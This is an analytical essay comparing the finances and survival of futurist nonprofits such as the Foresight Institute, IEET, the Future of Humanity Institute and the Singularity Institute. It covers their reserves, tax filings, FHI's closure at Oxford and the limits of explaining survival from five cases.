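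Eric Drexler, Christine Peterson and James Bennett founded the Foresight Institute to support the development of nanotechnology. Drexler hoped for machines that could build products molecule by molecule. When the US government began funding nanotechnology on a large scale after 2000, most of the money went to new materials and very small devices instead. Foresight renamed itself the Foresight Nanotech Institute in 2005 and went back to its old name in 2009.

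In the following years, it managed its finances more cautiously than the Singularity Institute did. The table uses the earlier measures of reserves and income concentration. A higher concentration index means less varied income.

| Year | Foresight's spending | Foresight: months of reserve | Singularity Institute: months of reserve | Foresight: concentration | Singularity Institute: concentration |
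|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $131,233 | 29.4 | 8.2 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 2011 | $155,161 | 23.2 | 5.4 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| 2012 | $150,780 | 27.3 | 6.9 | 0.93 | 0.45 |
| 2013 | $209,328 | 53.5 | 30.4 | 0.88 | 0.65 |

In 2011 Foresight spent about a sixth as much as the Singularity Institute and had a reserve that would last four times as long as the Institute's. But donors had restricted about half of Foresight's net assets at the end of 2012, and the unrestricted half would have covered only 14 months of spending.

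Foresight saved money mainly by having almost no staff. According to its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2013, it had no employees. It paid Peterson $10,000 for about 20 hours a week, or less than $10 an hour, and spent $57,604 on contractors. The president was unpaid and reported working one hour a week. Foresight still held a technical conference that year, awarded its research prizes and advised on international standards for nanotechnology.

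Foresight received $1.3 million in donations from 2009 to 2013, less than the Singularity Institute received in 2010 and 2011 alone. More than half of Foresight's money came in 2013, when gifts rose from $175,803 to $761,037. The return doesn't name the donors, but it lists $261,590 in gifts above the 2% limit for public support over the five years. If one private donor had supplied the whole increase in 2013, that excess would have been more than twice as large. The increase must therefore have come from several people or from another public charity, whose gifts are exempt from the limit.

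Foresight then ran three years of deficits totaling $292,489, which it covered from its 2013 surplus of $604,807. It grew much later, with spending rising from $402,505 in 2020 to $3.7 million in 2024, by which time it supported work on AI, longevity, neurotechnology and space. Bennett was still on its board in 2024. Drexler was not listed among the officers and directors in 2013 and later worked at FHI, so Foresight evidently survived without its best-known founder in a formal post, which the Singularity Institute never had to do.

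IEET was smaller still. Bostrom and the bioethicist James Hughes incorporated it in 2004 as a think tank on technology and society. From 2012 to 2019 it received so little that it could file electronic postcards instead of tax returns. It entered 2020 with about $1,840 and spent $713 that year. It later received larger gifts and had almost $900,000 by the end of 2025, though it still paid Hughes nothing.

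For 2023, IEET began filing the tax return for private foundations, which a charity must do if it fails the public support test. ProPublica's summary gives no reason for the change, but failing the test would be consistent with IEET's gifts, which totaled $16 in 2023 and $594,165 in 2024. The Singularity Institute had used small gifts in its matching drives partly to avoid failing this test.

### What Oxford gave FHI

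FHI started with security that the Singularity Institute lacked. Its founder, Bostrom, already worked in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy when James Martin, an information technology entrepreneur, was planning to fund research at the university. Bostrom was able to make his case through the university's development office. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford over £70 million, its largest gift at the time. A small part of that was enough to employ a few people at FHI for three years, the journalist Ough reports in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*.

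Oxford also gave FHI credibility. From 2008 to 2010, FHI's researchers had a much stronger publication record than the Singularity Institute's. They did not have to teach, although they worked on temporary contracts in an unattractive office. FHI began with human enhancement but turned increasingly to AI in the early 2010s. The Center for Genetics and Society's *End of the Future of Humanity*, a critical account, says this shift brought FHI much more money and a higher profile. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* was a bestseller, and Elon Musk became a donor.

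FHI had the broadest funding of the five groups. Its supporters included the insurer Amlin, the European Research Council, the Leverhulme Trust and Musk. In 2018 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of up to about £13.4 million over three years, much of it conditional on successful hiring.

### Why FHI closed

In late 2020 Oxford froze FHI's hiring and fundraising. The hiring freeze was especially serious because much of the Open Philanthropy grant depended on new staff. FHI remained open for more than three years but could not replace people who left. When it closed on 16 April 2024, it issued a statement blaming "increasing administrative headwinds" in the Faculty of Philosophy.

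Every former staff member whom Ough interviewed thought the university meant to restrict FHI's work. They complained that disbursing one small grant had taken 308 emails, and they named that amount of administrative work "the Oxford". More seriously, Jan Kulveit said the university's rules had kept him from extending to the whole world a forecasting project he led during the first wave of COVID-19. A philanthropic funder offered to pay, but accepting the money and hiring outside software engineers proved too difficult.

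FHI was also difficult to host. It had grown larger than the faculty that housed it, and most of its staff weren't philosophers. The university criticized staff for using Gmail and for traveling without risk assessments, and the faculty had to pay the monthly charges on a guest's SIM card that FHI forgot to cancel. These small problems added up, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had worked at FHI, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative".

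Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, said the faculty cared about well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI cared about "cool ideas that could improve the world".

Oxford has said little about its reasons. The faculty's chair declined to speak to Ough, and the university answered his detailed questions with a vague statement it had already released. His account therefore relies heavily on former staff, and the magazine that published it receives money from Open Philanthropy, FHI's biggest donor. But some of the most damaging evidence against FHI comes from its own people, who had no obvious reason to invent it. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who designed its program for young researchers, resigned in August 2021 with a letter saying that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, and Bostrom thought it set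 FHI back by about a year. The heavy public criticism of Bostrom in 2023 came too late to have caused the 2020 freeze.

FHI asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy, and staff told Ough that Oxford reacted badly. The university could prevent FHI from using any donor's money, whereas each large donor to the Singularity Institute could withdraw only his own. FHI was also part of a faculty rather than a separate charity, so it had no corporation of its own that could move to another city and continue working. Bostrom later wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020.

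The Singularity Institute's independence had drawbacks too, such as the weak controls that allowed the 2009 theft. FHI probably gained more than it lost from being part of the university in its first decade, when it needed money and respectability. The arrangement became dangerous once FHI could raise its own money but still needed permission to spend it.

### Testing the explanations for survival

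The groups that lasted did not differ in commitment from those that closed. More and Vita-More continued to work for transhumanism after closing their organization. FHI's staff accepted insecure contracts, and some of its administrators could have earned far more elsewhere. It would be hard to argue that any of these people cared less than those at Foresight or IEET.

Low costs are a better explanation, at least for legal survival. Foresight had almost no payroll during its lean years, and IEET survived on almost nothing. But the Extropy Institute closed even though it presumably didn't cost much either, since its main activities were mailing lists and occasional conferences. A board also needs a reason to continue. Low costs also can't explain how the Singularity Institute kept a paid staff, because it spent far more than Foresight and had a much smaller reserve.

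Groups with broader funding did not do better. FHI had the most varied supporters, yet it closed. Broad funding protects a group against losing a donor, but FHI closed for other reasons. Foresight's income was more varied than the Singularity Institute's in 2011 and much less varied in 2012, with no visible effect on either organization.

If survival means continuing to pay staff, large and loyal donors are the better explanation. The Singularity Institute had such donors and kept its staff. Foresight had much less money from 2010 to 2012 and relied on volunteers and contractors. The Extropy Institute had little financial support and closed. FHI's donors were still willing to pay when the university stopped it from growing, so its case does not count against this explanation. The Singularity Institute had rich supporters and was free to spend their gifts, and none of the other four organizations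 clearly had both advantages before 2013.

The groups' aims may have mattered too. All the groups whose history is clear changed direction, so flexibility alone explains little. The Extropy Institute's board could declare its aim achieved, but nobody could say in 2013 that AI had been made safe. In the 2011 plan on MIRI's website, the Singularity Institute called itself the only organization dedicated to reducing catastrophic risks from AI. The claim depended on the word "dedicated", because FHI also studied those risks, among others. But a donor who cared only about AI had few other groups to fund, whereas a transhumanist in 2006 had several.

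### Survivorship bias

The survivorship bias that Karnofsky warned donors about can also distort explanations of why groups last. Suppose 100 people found small futurist charities, and 90 of them are intensely committed. If 30% of the charities survive whether or not their founders are committed, 27 of the 30 survivors will have committed founders, as will 63 of the 70 that close. Someone who studies only the survivors may wrongly conclude that commitment kept them going.

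Including the Extropy Institute and FHI reduces this bias but doesn't remove it, because both were famous in their field and lasted at least sixteen years. A small group that started in 2001 and closed in 2003 would be a better comparison for judging the Singularity Institute's early luck, but such a group probably left no conference records, closing letter or magazine article. The survivors' budgets are easy to find, but the Extropy Institute's is missing from the table because the institute closed before the years for which ProPublica extracts figures.

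Five cases are also too few to separate several possible causes. If a coin toss decided whether each group had some feature, that feature would match the outcomes perfectly, in one direction or the other, one time in 16. Someone who checked ten unrelated features would have a 48% chance of finding at least one perfect match. For example, a philosopher founded and then ran both of the groups that closed, but none of the survivors. That is an implausible cause of closure, yet it matches the outcomes as well as rich donors and financial freedom do. The case for those two rests on knowing how they could help a group keep paying its staff.

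Some of these organizations shared people or donors, so they are not independent cases. Bostrom helped found both FHI and IEET, and he and Anders Sandberg, one of his first hires at FHI, had belonged to the Extropians' online community. Drexler worked at two of the groups, and Open Philanthropy funded both FHI and MIRI. A change in one donor's interests or one founder's reputation could affect several groups at once.

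A fairer test would follow every such group founded between, say, 1985 and 2005, including the forgotten ones. Official records alone would not be enough to identify them all, because the smallest charities did not have to file returns in those years.
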